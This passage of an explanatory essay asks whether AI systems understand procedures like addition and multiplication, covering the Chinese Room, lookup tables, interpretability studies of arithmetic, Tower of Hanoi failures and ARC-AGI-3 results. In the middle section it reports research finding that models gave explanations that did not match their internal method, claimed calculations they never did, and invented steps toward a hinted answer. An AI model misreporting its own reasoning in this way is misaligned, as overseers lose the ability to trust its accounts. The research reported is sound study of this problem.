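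Searle restated his case in Scientific American (1990), where he calls it a simple and decisive refutation that readers can try on themselves with any language they don't know. DeBellis, who built AI systems for business, thinks it proves less. In *Arguing with the Chinese Room*, he first objects that a judge would notice the long delays, so the room would fail the test that Searle assumes it passes. That is a practical problem, and a patient judge could ignore it. His better objection is that the room shows, at most, that *some* system could give good answers without understanding. It doesn't follow that every system that gives good answers lacks understanding, since that may depend on what is in the book.

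### Answers from a table

The simplest book is a table of ready-made answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that uses such a table. If conversations have a maximum length, there is a finite number of them, so programmers could, in principle, list every sensible one. The machine would look up the conversation so far and print the next line. Block argued that such a machine could pass as a person but would have no intelligence of its own, so intelligence must involve more than good conversation.

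This machine depends very little on speed. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015) point out in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* that looking up an entry takes about the same time however long the table is. The difficulty is storage. The table has to contain whole conversations, not just single questions, because the judge may ask, "Do you remember what my first question was?" Even if the conversations were limited to a modest length, they say, the table would not fit in the observable universe.

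In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque studies the same problem with addition, a much simpler skill than conversation. He imagines a Summation Room, where a person who doesn't know how to add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back the sum of each list by following a book.

Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and the divisions continue twenty levels deep. The person finds the right place and copies the number printed there. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person is not adding.

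But nobody could ever make Book A. It needs 10^200 entries, because there are 10^10 choices at each of twenty levels. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^100, and the usual estimate is about 10^80. A partial table would not help. In 2009, Levesque thought anyone could store at most about 10^20 entries, and the chance that a table of that size contains a random list is 1 in 10^180.

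Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains one small table, ten rows by ten columns, which gives the sum of any two digits as a number from 00 to 18. The rest is instructions. To add 7 to 068, for example, the person takes three steps:

- Look up 7 and 8, which gives 15. The last digit of the answer is 5.
- Look up the remaining 1 with the 6, which gives 07. The middle digit is 7.
- Look up the remaining 0 with the 0, which gives 00. The first digit is 0, and the answer is 075.

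The person starts with 000 and adds the last digit of each of the twenty numbers in this way. They write the last digit of the result on the answer slip and carry the other two over to the next column. After ten columns the sum is complete.

Levesque holds that someone who learns Book B really knows how to add, possibly without realising it. The book doesn't have to mention addition or even numbers, and it could use unfamiliar signs for the digits. He compares this to Bob, who speaks French, which is Alice's first language. Bob therefore knows how to speak Alice's first language, even if nobody has told him which language that is.

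The two books differ in whether they can be extended to longer lists, not in the size of their tables. A book with a table of 100 by 100 entries would handle two columns at a time, which amounts to working in base 100. A device that stored the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers would work in base ten billion. In binary, a table with four entries is enough. Levesque counts all of these as addition because a small change extends them to lists of any length, whereas Book A has nothing to extend. He would not say that someone can add if they only look up the sum of two ten-digit numbers in the device, because that single step gives no hint of how to add three.

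### Taking numbers apart

Multiplication works the same way. Colin could look up 47 × 36 in a booklet of 10,000 products. For two ten-digit numbers he would need 10^20 entries, and for two hundred-digit numbers he would need 10^200. His memorised times table has only a hundred entries, but with the rules for carrying and shifting, he can use it to multiply numbers of any length. So a machine of any feasible size that correctly multiplies long numbers must take them apart, work on the pieces and combine the results.

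It need not do so the way schools teach. Levesque mentions a method that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962. For 47 × 36, it starts with three products:

- 4 × 3 = 12, from the tens digits
- 7 × 6 = 42, from the ones digits
- (4 + 7) × (3 + 6) = 99, from the sums of the digits

Subtracting the first two products from the third leaves 99 − 12 − 42 = 45. The answer is 12 hundreds, 45 tens and 42 ones, or 1,692. This method needs three multiplications instead of the school method's four. Repeating the trick on smaller and smaller pieces of long numbers compounds the saving. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about a million small multiplications by the school method and about 59,000 by Karatsuba's.

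Colin could learn this recipe too, and would probably find it even more mysterious. Ruth might work out that she has to subtract the two products she already has because 99 includes them along with the tens she wants, 4 × 6 and 7 × 3. Karatsuba's method uses the structure of multiplication more cleverly than the school method does, but someone can carry it out with just as little understanding.

### What the size argument leaves open

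Block's argument works even if nobody builds his machine. If an imaginary table could converse well without intelligence, then conversing well and being intelligent are different things. That seems right as a point about what the words mean. Levesque's argument is about evidence. When a real machine correctly answers a huge range of unpredictable questions, we can be sure it isn't just looking up the answers.

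The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made this point with complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Gauvrit and colleagues list him among those who think the debate about machine intelligence must take these resources into account. Book B needs 600 look-ups for twenty numbers and 1,200 for forty, while the corresponding table grows from 10^200 entries to 10^400. A table of conversations also grows enormously as the conversations get longer, so it matters a great deal whether a program can hold a conversation with resources that grow only modestly. If it can, stored answers don't explain its success, and the comparison with Block's machine fails.

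But using structure may not amount to grasping it. Book B uses the structure of addition perfectly, yet its reader understands less than Colin, who at least knows that he is multiplying. The reader could not explain why the carry works, notice that an answer is far too small or switch to base 8. Whoever wrote the book could presumably do all three. Levesque therefore shows that the reader can add, in the sense of executing a method that works for any list, but he neither shows nor claims that the reader grasps the method.

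Levesque's final step is more doubtful. Conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers, so he concludes that faking it must be harder still, and that anyone who memorised a book good enough for the Chinese Room would understand Chinese. The first conclusion is convincing, since the book cannot be a table. The second relies on a feature of addition that understanding Chinese may not share. "Adding" names a kind of procedure, so whoever carries out such a procedure is adding, but Searle and his critics disagree about whether "understanding Chinese" names a procedure too. Levesque admits that nobody knows enough about such a book to argue rigorously about it.

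A method can also rely on structure that is real but shallow. In a multiple-choice test, a pupil multiplying a number that ends in 7 by one that ends in 6 might notice that 7 × 6 ends in 2 and tick the only answer that does. This works for numbers of any length, needs no large table and involves very little multiplication. But it fails when two answers end in 2, much as KataGo's far more sophisticated judgement failed on rings of stones. Gauvrit and colleagues suggest that minds depend on compression, which replaces a long list with a short description. They add that compression can't be enough to make a mind, since ordinary image files are compressed too.

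Defenders of the deflationary reading can go further and argue that we don't need understanding to explain anything a machine does. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, argue that a machine can use data to learn a sequence of steps that solves a problem, without any idea what the data or the problem means. Those steps account for everything the machine does.

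That is a reasonable default for a calculator, but if we applied it to everything, we would have to say that Ruth doesn't understand carrying either. A complete description of her nerve cells would presumably account for everything she writes without mentioning understanding. We say that she knows why the carry works because this helps us predict what she will do with base 8 or with hours and minutes. If the same description helps us predict what a machine will do in unfamiliar cases, we have the same reason to use it, and we don't need to settle first whether the machine is conscious.

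### Tests of grasp

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2013 that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate to draw useful conclusions. Ruth represents 47 as 4 tens and 7 ones, so she can replace the tens with eights and see what follows, or round 47 down to 40 to check an answer. Colin remembers the steps, so he also has a representation of the method, but he can do little with it except run through them. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, depending on how much someone can do with the representation.

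Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, turned this idea into a five-level scale for understanding algorithms. They define understanding by what it allows a person or a machine to do. Their main example is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the GCD is 3. The method works because any number that divides both 24 and 15 must also divide the remainder, 9.

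The last column of the table adds matching tasks in long multiplication.

| Level | What the solver must do | Euclid's algorithm | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get simple cases right | Find the GCD of 24 and 15 | Work out 12 × 4 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show every step | Find the GCD of 462 and 948, with the working | Work out 47 × 36, with the working |
| 3. Representation | Give instructions that work for any input | Write a program for it | Write instructions for a classmate |
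| 4. Exemplification and explanation | Find a case with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that takes the most steps with 55 | Find two numbers that need no carrying, or explain the carry with coins |
| 5. Extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning | Say what a change to the method or the input would do | Does doubling the larger number always add steps? | What happens to the carry in base 8? |

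The level 5 question about doubling is a good test because the answer is not obvious. Euclid's algorithm needs two divisions for 3 and 2 but only one for 6 and 2, so doubling the larger number can save a step.

Reid and Vempala note that an ordinary script, written in advance, could reach the first three levels by printing the answer, the working and its own code. Their boundary between shallow and deep learning therefore falls almost exactly between carrying out an algorithm and understanding it. Colin belongs at level 2 or 3, and Ruth at level 5.

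They tried the scale on students and on three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Besides Euclid's algorithm, they used the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which calculates how much can flow through a network of pipes with limited capacities. It finds a route with spare capacity, fills it and repeats until no such route is left. The analysis included 23 of the 34 students (10 doctoral students and 13 undergraduates) and left out those who said they did not understand the algorithm or who answered fewer than half of the questions.

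The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates on levels 4 and 5, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the first three. This is some evidence that the scale measures depth of understanding in people.

These results are dated, since much stronger models have replaced all three. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored about equally and did better than GPT-3.5 at every level. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall, though they beat it at level 5, and the models on average outscored the undergraduates on levels 3 to 5. The models also wrote code for an algorithm more reliably than they carried it out, while the students did the opposite. So for the models, a higher level was not always harder. A person who can program Euclid's algorithm can nearly always apply it to two numbers, but the same could not be assumed of these models.

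The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One task was to give a network in which the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm uses exactly six routes. The easy answer is six separate routes side by side. Of nine students, six gave that answer and three didn't try. None of the models' networks required six routes, and the ones that the researchers checked allowed five at most. In another task, GPT-3.5 tried to refute a true statement about the common divisor of three numbers. It calculated that both sides equalled 2, then stated that they were not equal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o identified their failed counterexamples but kept producing more, and GPT-4 sometimes ended in gibberish. No student did anything similar.

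Reid and Vempala decline to conclude from GPT-4's higher averages that it understood these algorithms better than an undergraduate, because they had few students, some of whom may have been tired. The failures with simple networks are another reason for caution. But GPT-4 also gave consistently good explanations and connected Euclid's algorithm with other parts of mathematics, which counts against the view that the models had no grasp at all. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares chatbots' understanding to people's understanding of quantum mechanics. People can use the equations to make predictions without knowing why the equations are as they are.

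A test of this kind has the same weakness as a test of sums, because someone can memorise explanations too. Colin could learn Ruth's sentence about tens and ones by heart. Euclid's algorithm is in many textbooks, and the models' training data probably included many of them. Reid and Vempala used random numbers in the calculations, so those exact questions were almost certainly new, but a request to explain a famous algorithm to a beginner is not new.

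Levesque's argument suggests asking about so many variations on long multiplication that nobody could have stored the answers. A teacher could invent a number system with a different base in each column, leave the sevens out of the times table, or introduce a rule that carries one place too far. The teacher could then ask which products would still come out right. Such changes are endless, so a solver who can reliably say what each would do must be using facts about why long multiplication works. Searle could still insist that the solver, if it is a computer, means nothing by its answers, but a teacher would no longer doubt that a pupil who could do this understood carrying.

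## What do language models do when they follow a procedure?

Colin multiplies the way his teacher taught him, so anyone who reads his working can see how he got 1,692. How a language model does a sum is harder to see, because two procedures are involved. The first is the algorithm that runs the network, which consists of multiplying and adding that a clerk could do on paper. Its instructions are the same whether the model is adding 36 and 59 or translating a poem, so they don't explain how it adds.

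The second procedure is the model's method for the task. Training produced this method without anyone writing it down, and it may differ from the textbook method. It can be wrong even when the computer carries out the first procedure perfectly. For example, a computer can do every multiplication in a forward pass correctly and still output the wrong product for 47 × 36. People who say that a model "just follows its algorithm" are right about the first procedure, but the interesting disagreements are about the second. Researchers study the second procedure by tracing the numbers inside a network, or by setting problems that only some methods can solve.

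### Addition on a clock

The clearest example comes from modular addition, a very simple task that works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do this kind of addition and worked out the entire method the networks learned.

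At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. Much later in training it began to get new ones right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. By then it was treating numbers as angles. On a clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

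The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosines of 270 and 150 degrees are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The rules give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by how well its angle matches. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87.

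The network widens that margin by repeating the calculation with several step sizes. If each hour counts as 150 degrees, for example, the right answer, 2, still scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, now score −0.87. The two sets of scores add up to 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the networks Nanda and colleagues analysed used between three and eight step sizes.

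Nanda and colleagues checked their account by examining the network's weights and removing parts of its internal signals. They also found that the improvement was less sudden than it looked. The trigonometric mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and training removed the memorised answers last. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that the network switches because the general mechanism is more efficient than the memorising one.

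In Levesque's terms, the network began with Book A, the table of answers, and ended with something like Book B. A faster computer would have finished the training sooner, but what the network learned was a method that works for sums it has never seen. Nobody would teach this method to a child, and the network can't explain it or adapt it to another task, so it executes the method without grasping it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a model that generates pictures of numbers also learned to add them with trigonometric rules. But different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same sums, so correct answers alone don't reveal which method a network uses.

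### A collection of rules of thumb

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues describe what the models learn as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons, the units of the network, respond to simple patterns in a sum and make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron responds when the result is between 4 and 6, and it promotes 5 most strongly.

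No neuron of this kind can do a sum alone, but several can do it together. If one favours answers in the nineties and another favours answers that end in 5, together they favour 95. This method is better than a table because the same few rules cover many sums that were not in the model's training data, but it is less reliable than the school method because the rules may not always single out the right answer.

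### Two routes to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement network that imitates the model using features, which are units that usually respond to something a person can name. Then they traced which features led to the answer.

The model added the two numbers by two routes at the same time. On the rough route, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact route, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, as most people have.

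Combining the rough estimate of 92 with the final digit, 5, gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate replaces the carry in the school method, and it only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have given 85.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the model's explanation doesn't match its method because it learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but learns to do sums by a separate process that comes with no explanation.

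This matters for tests of understanding, which often give credit for a good explanation. The model's explanation correctly describes a way to add 36 and 59 and would earn full marks on Reid and Vempala's scale, but it isn't evidence of how the model did the sum. People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking, and the nurses in Klein's research could at first give none. But most adults who add 36 and 60 and then subtract 1 can say that this is what they did.

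Longer explanations are not always more reliable. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares two calculations. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what the researchers saw inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer.

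The tracing also showed that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts that never mention addition. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model had therefore learned a reusable piece of arithmetic and applied it where addition was appropriate but nobody had asked for it. This counts in the model's favour, because knowing when a method applies is part of what separates Ruth from Colin.

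These findings all come from a few successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their technique gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Other models, or the same model on longer sums, may work differently.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Three disks take 7 moves, and ten take 1,023. The moves follow a simple pattern, which makes the puzzle a good test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure.

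*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. These models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, write a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success rate fell to nearly zero with more.

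The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides along a row. The models failed when the puzzle had four pieces of each colour and took 24 moves to solve. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens.

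These models had the steps and could not carry them out, although a few lines of ordinary code would have done so without a mistake. This fits poorly with the speed claim and with the usual picture of a machine that carries out steps perfectly but understands none of them. The models' results also varied strangely. Claude sometimes made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve, and it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

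### Output limits and impossible crossings

Critics replied within days. The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the model Claude Opus wrote. It makes three main objections:

- **Some answers were too long.** At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. One model even wrote that it would stop listing moves to avoid making its answer too long.
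- **Some puzzles were impossible.** In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the test counted these cases as failures.
- **A list of moves is the wrong thing to ask for.** When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right and took under 5,000 tokens. He did not run enough trials for reliable statistics.

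The second objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version of their paper. The first is much weaker. By Lawsen's own calculation, most models failed well before they ran out of room. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that had simply stopped early would have produced a short list of correct moves.

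As for the third, writing a program and carrying it out are different skills, and the models were better at writing it, as GPT-4 was with Euclid's algorithm. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi, like Euclid's algorithm, appear in many textbooks, so a correct program is weak evidence that the model understands the puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for only a few moves at a time to get around any limit on length. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

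A short puzzle can be harder for a model than a long one. When the researchers used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three. This is probably because a boat for four allows an easy routine, in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time. That takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The smaller boat allows no such routine and leaves few ways to succeed.

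### Small errors in long procedures

A model that seems to know a method may fail suddenly on larger problems because it doesn't really know the method. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that real reasoning should get worse gradually as a problem grows, whereas reliance on rules of thumb should lead to a sudden collapse. The researchers tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Success rates fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than half, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

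But a sudden collapse can have a simple explanation. If a careful person or a machine gets 99 percent of moves right, and one wrong move spoils the solution, the chance of solving the puzzle is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

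The solver in this table is equally good at every puzzle size, but its performance seems to collapse between five and eight disks. People who calculate by hand face the same problem, as astronomers in Lovelace's day found when calculating the motion of the moon.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) gives a more detailed version of this explanation. At each step of a long procedure, the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that it does this slightly wrong, and that the small errors add up until they change a token. Because the same faulty weights process many similar tokens, the errors tend to push in the same direction, so they add up faster than independent errors would.

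Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures how noisy the model is, and the other is the number of ways in which it can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The next table uses r = 0.0001 as an illustration, and compares the formula with independent slips that give the same accuracy at length 50.

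| Length of task | Independent slips | Errors that add up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 63% |
| 200 | 93% | 22% |
| 400 | 86% | 6% |

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt told the model to choose each disk by writing the move number in binary and finding the last 1. Move 6, for example, is 110, where the last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the list of moves got longer, closely following the formula.

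The exception was ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They rewrote the prompt to prescribe a single digit-by-digit method and avoided the word "addition". The errors then followed the formula. This suggests that a model can be made to follow a particular procedure, but may not use one consistently without such instructions.

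A good fit doesn't prove that the explanation is right. The two adjustable numbers change with the task and the model, and Raju and Netrapalli did not look inside the networks. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models. But the explanation led to a practical improvement. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label every digit with its place before multiplying, such as by writing 47 as 4x + 7. This made the right digits easier to find, and Flash became more accurate than Pro, the stronger model, was with an ordinary prompt.

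Another remedy is to divide the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a solver must average fewer than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves. The system treated each move as a separate task and had several runs of the model vote on it. An ordinary program kept track of the position, as the note on the desk does for Turing's forgetful clerk.

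Some of the failures from 2025 no longer occur. Models can solve the River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, and a system built around a model can solve an enormous Tower of Hanoi. But Utsho and colleagues still found the sharp drop in performance on long tasks in their 2026 tests. Stronger models have appeared since and may well manage more disks, but if small errors cause the drop, these models will still have a limit when they work without checks.

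### Planets without gravity

A model can also predict correctly without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict them very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, which explains those paths by a force between two bodies that falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles.

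The researchers gave the model a small amount of new information and tested how it filled in the rest. Someone who thinks in terms of Newton's law should be able to work out the forces on a planet from a few examples, but the model couldn't. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described its predicted forces, they got a law that made no physical sense.

The deflationary reading fits this case well, since the model had the right answers without the reason for them. But people often succeed this way too. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses their work to illustrate the difference between fitting a curve and finding a cause, and argues that the biases built into a transformer help determine which it learns to do.

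That may also be why the result differs from the one for modular addition. The small network had to find a general rule to get new sums right, but a model can extend a smooth curve without learning what bends it. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on tests of this kind also did better when they were trained further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying laws.

### Definitions that don't carry over

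Language models have read about Newton's law and can state it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models can use what they state. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A model has a potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers the questions that would normally show understanding, without understanding the concept. For example, it might correctly explain that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, then write a third line that doesn't rhyme with the first.

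Mancoridis and colleagues describe such failures as pervasive and conclude that researchers should reconsider the tests they use to measure AI. An exam can be short because people who misunderstand a subject do so in fairly predictable ways. If a pupil correctly explains how to carry in addition, a teacher can usually assume that the pupil will also carry correctly. If a model can give the same explanation and still get the sum wrong, the teacher can infer much less from its explanation.

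Pupils also sometimes recite a definition that they can't apply. A model that does this has still learned something, since giving a correct definition takes some knowledge. But the study undermines the assumption that a model that gives a good answer on one test can do everything a person who gave that answer could do. The models it tested are more than a year old, and it doesn't show how often newer ones fail in this way.

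### Problems that look familiar

Many of these failures seem to happen when a problem resembles a well-known one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares the flexibility of models and people, and concludes that the models respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the weakness is not confined to the models of 2025.

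People make the same kind of mistake when they answer the bat-and-ball puzzle without checking. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the test resembles asking people for the first answer that comes to mind. It is a fair test of quick judgement, but it doesn't show what the models could do with time to check.

Familiarity can also make models look better than they are. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 papers, which suggests that the 2025 papers were easier, but the models did worse on them, possibly because the 2024 problems had been online for longer and were in their training data. Students who had already seen the answers would have the same advantage, but exam organisers try to prevent this, whereas a model's training data may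 include almost anything that was on the internet.

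## Do machines still win when speed is taken out of the comparison?

A computer can often make thousands of attempts while a person makes one. Researchers reduce this advantage by counting moves instead of seconds, giving people and machines the same time or money, or limiting the number of attempts. None of these methods completely removes the effect of speed. A machine that makes few moves may still calculate an enormous amount before each one. With equal time, the faster side gets more done, and equal money favours the cheaper side. When only the number of attempts is limited, each attempt can still run for days.

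Chess networks play well without search, but they were trained on millions of games with the same rules. Playing a game well is harder when nobody has explained its rules.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small computer games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but has to find out what the keys do and how to win. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Of the 135 games, 110 are private.

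The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The score for a level depends on how many actions the machine takes, compared with a typical person who completed it:

score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1 percent. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent. Official runs are stricter, because the Foundation stops the machine after five times the human number of actions. A machine that uses fewer actions than the person can earn up to 115 percent on a level, which can offset weaker levels, but no game counts for more than 100 percent.

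This scoring makes trial and error expensive. The Foundation also checked that random play almost never completes a level after the easy first one.

In March 2026 the best models scored below 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.50 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok-4.20 0.10. They had plenty of computing power. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the slightly newer GPT-5.5 used about $10,000 worth of computing power to score 0.43 percent.

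The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by the sixth move of one game that one key rotated a container and another poured paint. But it never worked out that it had to line up the container and dip it to reproduce a picture in the corner. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, an old arcade game with a paddle and a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory. Running GPT-5.5 on faster chips would not have corrected that mistake.

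### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent in September 2026, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. Both scores are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which the Foundation uses to test companies' models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference:

- The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The model is in much the same position as Turing's forgetful clerk.
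- The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

Neither harness gives the model any information about the rules. OpenAI had argued for the extra memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

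OpenAI preferred the higher score, but its argument is sound. A person who forgot every thought after every move would play badly too. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember their earlier thoughts.

Astra, run with the Provider Adapter harness at the highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a machine able to solve the games would need to explore much more than a person.

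Astra also wrote down how the games worked, using a compact notation it invented for objects, rules and plans. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes list planned changes in order, such as extending one mechanism to length 3 and then retracting another to length 2.

In a separate test that let Astra run its own code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards. It then wrote programs to handle fighting and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

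This looks more like Ruth's grasp of multiplication than Colin's. Astra predicts what a rule will do and corrects the rule when it is wrong. Its notes may not show how it chose its moves, since Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the method it used. The programs are stronger evidence because they are useful only if their predictions are correct. Still, these games are small and follow fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

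### Did the search move inside the machine?

The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't count reasoning. Banwait (2026) points out in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that this favours machines that plan extensively before they move. A machine could write its own copy of the game, try a million sequences of moves in the copy, and then play the shortest one that works. It would get an excellent score through what is essentially brute force.

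Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that works very much like this:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness replays all earlier moves in the program and reports any wrong predictions.
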